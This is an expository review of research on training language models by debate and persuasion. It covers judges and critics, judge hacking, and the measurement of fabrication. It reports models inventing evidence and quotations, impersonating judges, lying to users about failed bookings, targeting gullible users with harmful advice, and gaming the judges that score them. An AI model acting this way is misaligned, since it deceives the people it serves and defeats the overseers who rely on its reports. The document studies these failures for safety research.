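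Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones on 500 questions held out of training. Radhakrishnan read about thirty debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the debaters had learned to find better evidence. But judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, which is what one would expect if training improved speeches for true and false answers about equally. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of clear improvement was more likely due to the limits of the models than to a flaw in debate.

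Training the judge on questions with known answers worked better, raising its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without the speeches stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at weighing speeches. It also did better on debates between unequal opponents, although a large difference in skill still lowered its accuracy.

### Learning from the judge's confidence

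*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. It also used QuALITY, with two-turn debates in which both sides spoke at once. The debater was the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small open model. It first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. For every two of these examples, the researchers added one ordinary instruction example so that the model would not lose its ability to follow instructions.

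The researchers also trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic.

The debater then trained against a copy of itself. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each, so two turns led to four endings. The judge read each finished debate and reported its confidence that the debater's answer was correct. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence across the endings that followed from it.

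Each pair of speeches became a training example. The usual method for learning from such pairs, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. For speeches y₀ and y₁, the target probability that y₀ is better is

P = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference in reward counts. For instance, suppose the endings after y₀ leave the judge 80% and 60% confident, and those after y₁ leave it 50% and 40% confident. The rewards are 0.70 and 0.45, so P = σ(1.75), or about 0.85. If the rewards were 0.70 and 0.68, P would be only about 0.53, and the pair would have little influence on the model. The usual method would treat both as plain wins for y₀.

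The model's own preference between the speeches is

P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]).

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, π_ref is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β, set to 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Training reduces the cross-entropy between the two preferences,

H = −P·log P_θ − (1 − P)·log(1 − P_θ),

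which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The full objective adds a small term, with a weight of 0.005, that encourages the model to make the better speech more likely. The correct answer appears nowhere in it, so the judge's opinion is the only guide.

In each of two rounds of training, the researchers drew 7,512 pairs, three from each side of 1,252 questions. The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions, and the final one won 67%. On 433 new questions, judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, winning the judge over about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate with them.

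### Evidence, repetition and rebuttal

Debaters and consultants learned different habits. After training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Consultants' speeches contained about 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent discourages the consultants' habits because an unsupported speech looks worse next to a well-supported one. However, Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training.

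The researchers also tested the speeches on GPT-4o, which had not taken part in the training. The correlation between each version's win rate before this judge and before the original one was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Versions of the debater that won more often before the original judge therefore also tended to win more often before GPT-4o, while consultants seem partly to have learned what worked on one judge. But both judges were OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, so they may share weaknesses that other listeners do not have.

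A debater that quotes more can still argue carelessly. In one sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, one debater claims the story explicitly presents the trip as missionary work, and quotes a character who looks forward to having many children. The other claims the story explicitly gives money as the motive, and quotes a grandfather's boast about a past fortune. Both quotations are real, but neither explicitly states the motive claimed. In their second speeches, the debaters use almost the same phrase to accuse each other of misinterpreting a character's words.

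The rebuttals in these debates seem to have helped the judge little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with several kinds of consultancy, averaging over versions of the models from different stages of training. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 72% when they averaged its confidence over two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and 75% when it read both consultants' speeches together. Debate, which also let the two sides respond to each other, reached 77%. Judges were also as accurate after one turn, when neither side could reply, as after two.

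Most of debate's advantage over a lone consultant therefore came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. This is a weak test of rebuttal, because the debaters were small models that may have been bad at it. Still, the training gave little sign of teaching the skill that Irving and colleagues counted on most, which was exposing an opponent's lie.

### How a model fools its judge without an opponent

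Training a model against a judge alone provides a baseline for seeing what debate changes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a model from the Qwen3 family answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training pushed the model towards the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, so that training would have many wrong answers to work on.

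If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because f cannot exceed 1. A model that is right 20% of the time can inflate its pass rate by up to 80 percentage points, while a model right 90% of the time can inflate it by at most 10. Judge hacking is therefore most dangerous on tasks where the model is often wrong.

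The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly set out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong, so the judge was not simply careless about length or formatting. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more wrong answers after training. Even when a panel of three judges all had to agree, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when a prompt only told it to solve the problem again. This remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem, as this one nearly always could, but developers want debate for tasks that the judge cannot solve.

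### Adding a trained critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this kind of hacking in the mathematics debates described earlier. The model in training was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In one comparison condition, a generator trained against the same judge with no critic. In another, an answer checker that was always correct replaced the judge.

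Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all verdicts are right and about 0 when they are no better than chance. The coefficient counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so it falls whether the generator or the critic is fooling the judge. It declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

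On problems kept out of training, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer checker. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between learning from the judge alone and learning from correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps accuracy high even if they train for too long.

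The comparison has some weaknesses. It uses three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer checker. The four runs with a critic differed in their word limits and prompts. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the model in debate at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles balanced. This may have delayed some of the hacking, although accuracy stayed level long after the roles had stopped improving.

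Without a critic, the generator also learned to impersonate the judge or an opposing critic in its comments, sound authoritative, and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained an impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge wrote shorter explanations, down from 3,000 words to 500, and increasingly accepted what it read.

With a critic in the debate, the generator did not develop the same hacking habits late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The absence of those hacking habits matters more than the two points of accuracy for whether training affects how models treat users. Reinforcement learning with no critic made the model's first answers, which users would see, more manipulative.

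### What the critic learned

The critic did less well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work. They now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

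Within those limits, the critic learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes earned part of the reward but rarely won most of the judge's eight votes. When it had 150 words, the critic also used bold text and emphatic language. The researchers identified these habits from a partly automated reading of transcripts and give no figures on how common most of them were.

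The critic ended up behaving the same way under both of its prompts. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. It earned the most reward when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right, and this incentive outweighed the instruction.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, but reward also outweighed this instruction. At first the generator obeyed, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it was solving problems normally and had reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Correct answers were presumably the easiest way for it to win. The critic, however, could win only by objecting, so training gave it no reason to be honest about a good solution.

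The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, wrote in capital letters and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Some of its objections were still sound, mostly about numbers that the generator had copied wrongly. When the generator could reply, the judge returned to the mathematics and its verdicts improved, which made debate better at supervising the generator's first answer. But the replies also used bold text, capitals and accusations, so the extra turn gave the model more practice with these tactics.

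Another experiment shows why honest criticism is hard to teach. The researchers held the generator fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned well when it only had to say whether each solution was right. It improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or hard to change. The critic could often recognise a correct solution without being able to convince the judge, which leaves room for a strategy that persuades by means other than honest criticism.

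A developer might avoid these habits by leaving the critic untrained, so that it has no debate habits to pass on. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both roles together is essential. But those runs were small parts of one project, so an untrained critic is still worth testing.

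### When the critic overpowers the judge

Another team ran a similar experiment on mathematics at about the same time, with a different result. Its generator became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

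The generator could improve while the judge deteriorated because training favours correct solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns twice as much reward on average. A developer who tracked only the quality of answers would see steady progress and might miss that the same model was learning to pressure the judge.

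Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. The other team's starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions. The team therefore weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, on which both the generator and the critic could still improve. They also updated all the model's parameters.

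The room to improve could plausibly affect the critic as well as the generator. If most solutions are correct, the critic has few real mistakes to find but is still rewarded more for objecting. On harder problems, it has more real errors to report. This does not explain everything, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also began to dominate when they removed its word limit, and it made similar spurious objections when arguing to the weakened judge. Having the last word cannot explain the difference, since the critic also had it in their main experiment.

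In both experiments, therefore, critics learned the same behavior when their reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. The amount of damage varied between the experiments, and appears to depend on the judge, the problems and the limits on what the critic may write. In a review of this work, Carro and colleagues call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

### Choosing persuasion or truth as the goal

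All these debaters trained to win, so their results cannot show how training for truth would have changed them. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared the two goals using the same debates about QuALITY passages. They evolved the prompts that told a model how to argue and left its weights unchanged. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The deception prompts included "You invent data" and "You lie". In each of 20 generations, they dropped the weaker half of most families and had a model write variations on the rest.

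The persuasion goal rewarded prompts for winning debates, whichever answer they defended. The truth goal rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge choose correctly. The gap between accuracy on the questions used for evolution and accuracy on new questions was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for prompts evolved for persuasion. On new questions, these prompts were often at least as accurate as those evolved for truth. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competing to persuade teaches more transferable reasoning.

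The design of the comparison partly favours persuasion. Some runs used only three or five questions, and the truth goal selects prompts that happened to score well on those questions, so their scores should fall on new ones. The persuasion goal does not select for correct answers, so accuracy should fall less. Accuracy on new questions is a better test, and there persuasion kept up surprisingly well for a method that never used an answer key. But with 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, truth generalised slightly better, which suggests that its disadvantage shrinks when there is enough data.

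How the prompts evolved shows more about which habits win. In an example run with the smallest model, rational prompts improved fastest and led the other families until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. This is one late change in one run, so the evidence is thin, and a prompt's family does not show whether its speeches were false. Still, it is a reason to expect that honest methods might work best at first, and deceptive ones only once the competition is strong. Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deception.

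### What makes a judge easy to hack

The DeepMind results leave open whether hacking gets worse because the model outgrows its judge or because the judge is poor. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in twelve pairings and no critic. The models' accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve under any judge, but judges accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance.

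Wang scored hacking by how much it raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the share rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Hacking scores tended to be lower for judges that were better at rating a correct answer above a wrong one (a correlation of −0.69 over the twelve pairings, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, the score was lower for the larger judge. Judges of similar size from different families could still have very different scores, and three with seven or eight billion parameters had scores of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

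Two planned comparisons went against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how soon the judge is fooled. In one, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But Wang had only two to four runs for each pairing and could not formally separate the judge's quality from its lead over the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved problems about as well as that model, so the study provides little evidence about the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

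The errors that got past the judges look innocent. In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Readers wouldn't call this manipulative, but a user might accept such a fluent mistake for the same reason the judge did.

Kenton and colleagues also trained their models again on a fifth of the original problems. The model that learned from correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model that learned from the judge lost far less of its reward. Learning to convince a judge therefore generalised more easily than learning mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are tied to particular questions. If so, a trick learned on a few problems can work on many others,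 provided the listener has the same weakness.

### Which habits are argument and which are tricks

These habits differ in whether they help a debater more when its answer is true. Quoting the source does when the judge can trust the quotations, because a true answer usually has more support in the text. Pointing out a real gap in a proof does too, since sound proofs have fewer gaps. If a generator learns to justify each step because a critic will attack it, that habit would also help users, who can follow the reasoning more easily.

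Length, repetition and capital letters fail the test because they are equally available to both sides. Invented quotations are worse, since a debater with real evidence has less need of them. Impersonating the judge is hardly an argument at all. These tricks matter for users because they fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

Some habits fall between the two. The critic's question about real or complex numbers could be a fair objection to a badly worded problem, but it is a trick if the critic knows that the answer doesn't depend on it. The debaters in the story about the travelling family quoted accurately but overstated what the quotations showed. A quotation checker would pass both speeches, and a user who saw only one would probably find it well supported.

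In the DeepMind experiment, the crudest tricks in the generator's answers came from training without a critic, so debate improved the answers that users would see. Debate did teach some tricks, mostly to the critic, but the same model played both roles. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and the judge's performance, and listed persuasion, deception and sycophancy among the behaviours that future work should connect to debate training.

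## What does persuasion training do when no opponent answers back?

In the DeepMind experiment, the generator learned its crudest tricks when it trained without a critic, but it still had mathematics problems to solve, so a correct answer remained a good way to convince the judge. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) removed both the opponent and the mathematics problems. It rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief, and the models learned to invent evidence. Older experiments that rewarded models for people's approval had similar results, though one of them has since drawn serious criticism. How far these findings apply to debate depends on how much of this behavior an opponent would have prevented.

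### A prosecutor without a defence counsel

The game uses records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and another plays the juror, and nobody speaks for the defendant. Only the prosecutor sees a numbered list of evidence from the real case, such as a constable's testimony. The prosecutor makes three speeches of about 500 words each. After each speech, the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

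The researchers told the prosecutor to choose the evidence most likely to lead to a conviction and to be honest about what it presented. They told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence but that anything it revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to doubt an invented witness.

The prosecutors were small open models from the Qwen3 family, with four and eight billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. Some games had a neutral juror, who began at a 50% probability of guilt. Others had a stubborn juror, who began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. For a game τ, the reward was

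r(τ) = μ₃(τ) − μ₀ + 0.1·r_f(τ),

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and r_f is a score for keeping to the required format. A prosecutor that moves the stubborn juror from 10% to 85% earns 0.75 plus the small format bonus. No term in the formula refers to the evidence, or to whether the defendant committed the crime.

### Which strategies count as misaligned

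To track how the speeches changed, Wei and colleagues extended an existing list of persuasion techniques to 42 strategies. They class 31 as aligned, including logical argument and citing evidence, and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies include distortive ones, which corrupt the information the listener receives, and coercive ones, which pressure the listener.

| Misaligned strategy | Group | What the persuader does |
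|---|---|---|
| False information | Distortive | Introduces evidence that is not on the list |
| Misrepresentation | Distortive | Distorts an item that is on the list |
| False promises | Distortive | Offers a benefit that will never arrive |
| Rumours | Distortive | Presents gossip or hearsay as part of the record |
| Belief coercion | Coercive | Dictates the verdict or the probability the listener should hold |
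| Authority impersonation | Coercive | Speaks as an official who is entitled to give orders |
| Procedural manipulation | Coercive | Misstates the rules, for example by shifting the burden of proof |
| Social punishment | Coercive | Uses group pressure to force agreement |
| Creating dependency | Coercive | Makes the listener rely on the persuader |
| Discouragement | Coercive | Undermines the listener's confidence |
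| Threats | Coercive | Threatens bad consequences |

The line between aligned and misaligned strategies is sometimes debatable. The aligned strategies include time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and playing to what the listener already believes, some of which El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call manipulation. No strategy on the list covers leaving out evidence that favours the defendant. A prosecutor's claim that the probability of guilt now exceeds 90% counts as belief coercion, though many people would accept it from an advocate. False information is the clearest category, because anyone can check a speech against the evidence list.

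The Qwen model that played the juror also labelled the strategies in each game. To count fabrications, it extracted every person, object, document, date or number that a speech presented as fact but that was not in the case. It did not count exaggerations or far-fetched inferences. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which corrects for chance agreement). This agreement is reassuring, but the students had already seen the verdicts they were checking. The 30 games also came only from models before training and models trained with penalties for misaligned strategies, not from the models that fabricated most.

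### From one invention to six

Training made both models more persuasive. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by 0.49 on average, and the larger one raised it by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.90. Over those steps, fabricated claims in games with this juror rose from about one per game to more than six.

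The number of distinct misaligned strategies per game grew less, by somewhat more than 25%. The models already used several of these strategies before training, so the larger change was in how much they invented. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased most. By the end of training, the smaller model invented something in 73% of games when trained against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one.

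One transcript shows why. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. After the first speech, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and objected that there was no eyewitness or confession. The prosecutor identified this gap in its private reasoning, and in its second speech it produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a pub, with times given to the minute, which could not have existed because the trial was held no later than 1913.

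The prosecutor had used the juror's doubts to work out what to invent. A model could do the same with a sceptical user who asks for stronger proof but does not check it. Demanding evidence protects a listener only if false evidence is harder to supply than true evidence, which was not the case in this game.

Wei and colleagues also looked for the strategies associated with the largest changes in belief across 8,800 games. The games were played under different instructions, some of which told the prosecutor to use a single named strategy. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions produce better speeches, so they subtracted the average effect of each case and each combination of model and instructions from the juror's final belief. They then correlated the remainder with the presence of each strategy. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of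 the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener to judge by) also had strong positive correlations.

These are correlations, so they cannot prove that inventing evidence moved the juror, but they suggest that the model could have earned a high reward by arguing more logically. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the reward does not distinguish between the two kinds of strategy, so training favours whichever is easier to discover. For a small model, making up a confession may be easier than building a better argument from a constable's testimony.

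### Houses and herbal tea

The trained prosecutors were then tested on two tasks they had not practised. In one, a seller who knows facts about a house, such as whether it has a garage or is quiet, tries to persuade a buyer to attend a viewing. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to improve their energy levels, using facts such as that exercise helps and herbal tea does not. Fabricated claims rose substantially in both tasks, more than doubling for the larger model.

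The nutrition task is the closer of the two to ordinary assistance, since its aim is harmless and a patient could reasonably ask an assistant for such advice. But it has only 28 variations, all built from the same five facts, so it provides little evidence about health advice in general. In both tasks, the researchers told the model to persuade someone, and the listener was another model.

A model that learned to invent evidence in court also invented features of houses, which is evidence that a method can carry over from one persuasion task to another. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained prosecutors also make things up when they have no side to argue, such as when summarising a contract or answering a factual question. They also did not test whether people would believe the inventions.

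### Does the model know it is inventing?

When a model presents a false claim, it may or may not have detected that the evidence does not support it. Wei and colleagues call the first case deception and the second hallucination, and they tried to tell the two apart by asking models about their own fabrications.

The researchers collected 100 invented claims each from the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model from each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. One version of the question gave the model the case and the evidence list without mentioning the trial game. The other replayed the conversation up to the moment before the invented claim, when a judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. A model that calls the claim false can recognise the invention, so presenting it to the juror looks like deception, whereas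 a model that calls it true may have mistaken its own invention for fact.

Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, presumably because they had become more brazen. But when shown the same fabrications, models from later in training recognised fewer of them than earlier models did. Models also made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor than when they were asked outside the game. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication comes from deception and some from the model not recognising that it is fabricating.

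The test is better at detecting knowledge than ignorance. A model that says a claim is false has shown that it can tell, but one that says it is true may either have missed the falsehood or be standing by the prosecution's story, as 100 steps of training had rewarded it for doing. The second explanation fits the higher error rate in role.

The difference matters for choosing a remedy, though it matters little to a listener who has been misled, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not depend on it. If models fabricated mainly because they could not recognise fabrications, teaching them to spot fabrications should help. Wei and colleagues tried this by adding a second training objective, in which the model labelled statements as true or false in the middle of a trial. The statements included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, real evidence with one detail changed,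 and the models' own fabrications.

The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Lack of knowledge was therefore not the only cause. Training still rewarded convincing falsehoods, so the models had no reason to avoid them even though they could now recognise them.

### What penalties achieved and what they cost

Before any reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the misaligned ones reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Wei and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, argue 200 of the cases, discarded every game that contained a misaligned strategy, and trained the prosecutors to imitate the remaining 614 games. This reduced misaligned strategies more, by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for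 the larger one.

Most of this gain disappeared once training rewarded the prosecutors only for the juror's belief. In one transcript, a model lists the strategies it must avoid, promises to make no false claims, and then describes a letter that was not in the evidence. The model dates the letter 1 November 1849 and calls that a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

The researchers had more success when they changed the reward itself. They subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the labelling model found in a game:

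r(τ) = μ₃(τ) − μ₀ + 0.1·r_f(τ) − 0.3·Σₖ xₖ(τ),

where xₖ is 1 if strategy k appears anywhere in the game and 0 if it does not. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies per game had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. When the models had also trained on GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, it fell by 72.1% and 60.5%.

The penalties limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Training for belief alone, from the plainer original prompt, had raised their effect on the juror's belief by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger one. Under the penalties, the effect grew during training by 27.3% and 26.0% without the clean examples, and by 31.0% and 48.5% with them. Wei and colleagues judge that combining the penalties with the clean examples gives the prosecutors about the same balance between persuasiveness and misaligned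 strategies as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are far more capable models.

The formula may be one reason coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones. Suppose honest speeches would leave the stubborn juror at 45%, for a reward of 0.35, while an invented confession would take the juror to 95%. Inventing the confession would earn 0.85 without the penalty and 0.55 with it, which is still more than honesty would earn. And because xₖ records only whether a strategy appeared, a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without a further penalty. A penalty for each fabricated claim might work better, though the researchers did not try it.

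The same model also assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could have learned partly to avoid phrases that this model notices, which would be another form of judge hacking. The printed transcripts suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. In the case of the sailor's bag, a prosecutor trained with penalties argued from the constable's testimony and invented no note or video. The juror's probability of guilt still rose to 82% after two speeches. But neither speech mentioned that Ackerman's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself, which the defence would certainly have raised.

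### Training on approval

Before Wei and colleagues rewarded changes in belief, other researchers had studied rewards based on approval, the kind used to train most assistants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to choose one of two answers about a QuALITY passage and argue for it, much as in open consultancy. The reward came from a second model that imitated people's ratings. People then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, with the long passage in front of them.

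Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved of its answers more often. When the reward model had learned from verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. Wen and colleagues reported a similar effect in programming, where the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. They attributed these increases to habits such as selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers and writing programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

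Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in Wen and colleagues' code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and could not find evidence for the original claims. Until someone reruns the other experiments with the bugs fixed, the reported size of the effect is unreliable. In the blog version of the critique, they say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

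One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped lead a study of that incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test situations, but it began to behave badly after a few rounds of training on the ratings.

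In one situation, a user asked the assistant to book a table or a ticket, and the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another situation, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a transplant medication. They gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

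Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and gave the model background notes on each user. In the most troubling result, the model learned to behave badly with those users and well with the others. For example, when the notes described a chef as independent, it said it would help him find the causes of his anger. When they described the same chef as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no increase after training, and they showed no difference for the model trained with 2% of such users.

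The remedies had mixed results here too. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. For instance, when a user mentioned a film festival, it warned that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. This involves no lie, and it would be harder for a user to notice than a ticket that never arrives.

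All the users in this work were models. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem, because even a few real users who reward bad advice could be enough for a model to learn to give it to them. That depends on whether the model can identify those users, and real users are rarely labeled as gullible.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, later tested whether such training makes a model dishonest in other situations. They simulated about 20,000 therapy conversations and trained a model of similar size on the ones that users rated highly. They measured how often the model's statements contradicted its own beliefs on DeceptionBench, a test unrelated to therapy. The deception rate was 26.9% before training and 27.9% after training with only well-intentioned users. When 10% of users were biased, meaning they welcomed harmful support, the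 rate was 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the training method. With 20% biased users, it was lower under one method, at 28.8%. When all users were biased, it reached 36.5% under that method and 32.2% under the other.

The effect is small and uneven, but it matters because Hu and colleagues tested the model on tasks outside its training more fully than the house or nutrition test did. However, their test puts the model under pressure to lie, so it does not show how honest the model is in a conversation without that pressure.

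### Is a prosecutor like a debater?

The Old Bailey prosecutor is a reasonable guide to debaters. It argues for guilt in every case, whatever the evidence suggests, as a debater must argue for its assigned answer. It is rewarded when the listener believes it, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, where consultants trained without an opponent also became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. Its listener cannot read the source, and neither can the judges in most debates about stories. Its main fault has already appeared in debate training, where Kenton and colleagues' critic invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge.

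The obvious difference is that nobody could tell the juror that the note did not exist. Suppose again that an honest case leaves the juror at 45% and an invented confession takes them to 95%. Now give the defendants a counsel who exposes the invention with probability q, after which the juror returns to 10%. On average, inventing the confession leaves the juror at

0.95·(1 − q) + 0.10·q = 0.95 − 0.85q,

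which is higher than 0.45 only if q is below about 0.59. With these made-up numbers, a counsel who exposed six inventions in ten would make fabrication a losing strategy, and training would discourage it. The letter from 1849 would have been easy to expose, because its date did not fit the prosecutor's own account.

However, an opponent who spots an invention must still persuade the juror that it is one. If one side says a note exists and the other denies it, a juror who cannot see the evidence has to guess. Debates about stories solve this with verified quotations. The Old Bailey game has no such tool, and the researchers told the juror that everything it heard was true. Wei and colleagues therefore removed both the opponent and the means of checking, so their results cannot show which would have done more to prevent fabrication.

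The missing opponent also changes what the experiment implies about the alternatives to debate. Training on approval has no opponent either, so if models learn to fabricate because nobody contradicts them, that is a reason to add an opponent, and it counts against ordinary feedback more than against debate. Williams and colleagues' results on targeting point the same way. They note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it cannot adapt its tactics to that person. Similarly, a debater that faces the same judge in every round can learn what works on that judge, but it gets no practice at picking out the more gullible of two users.

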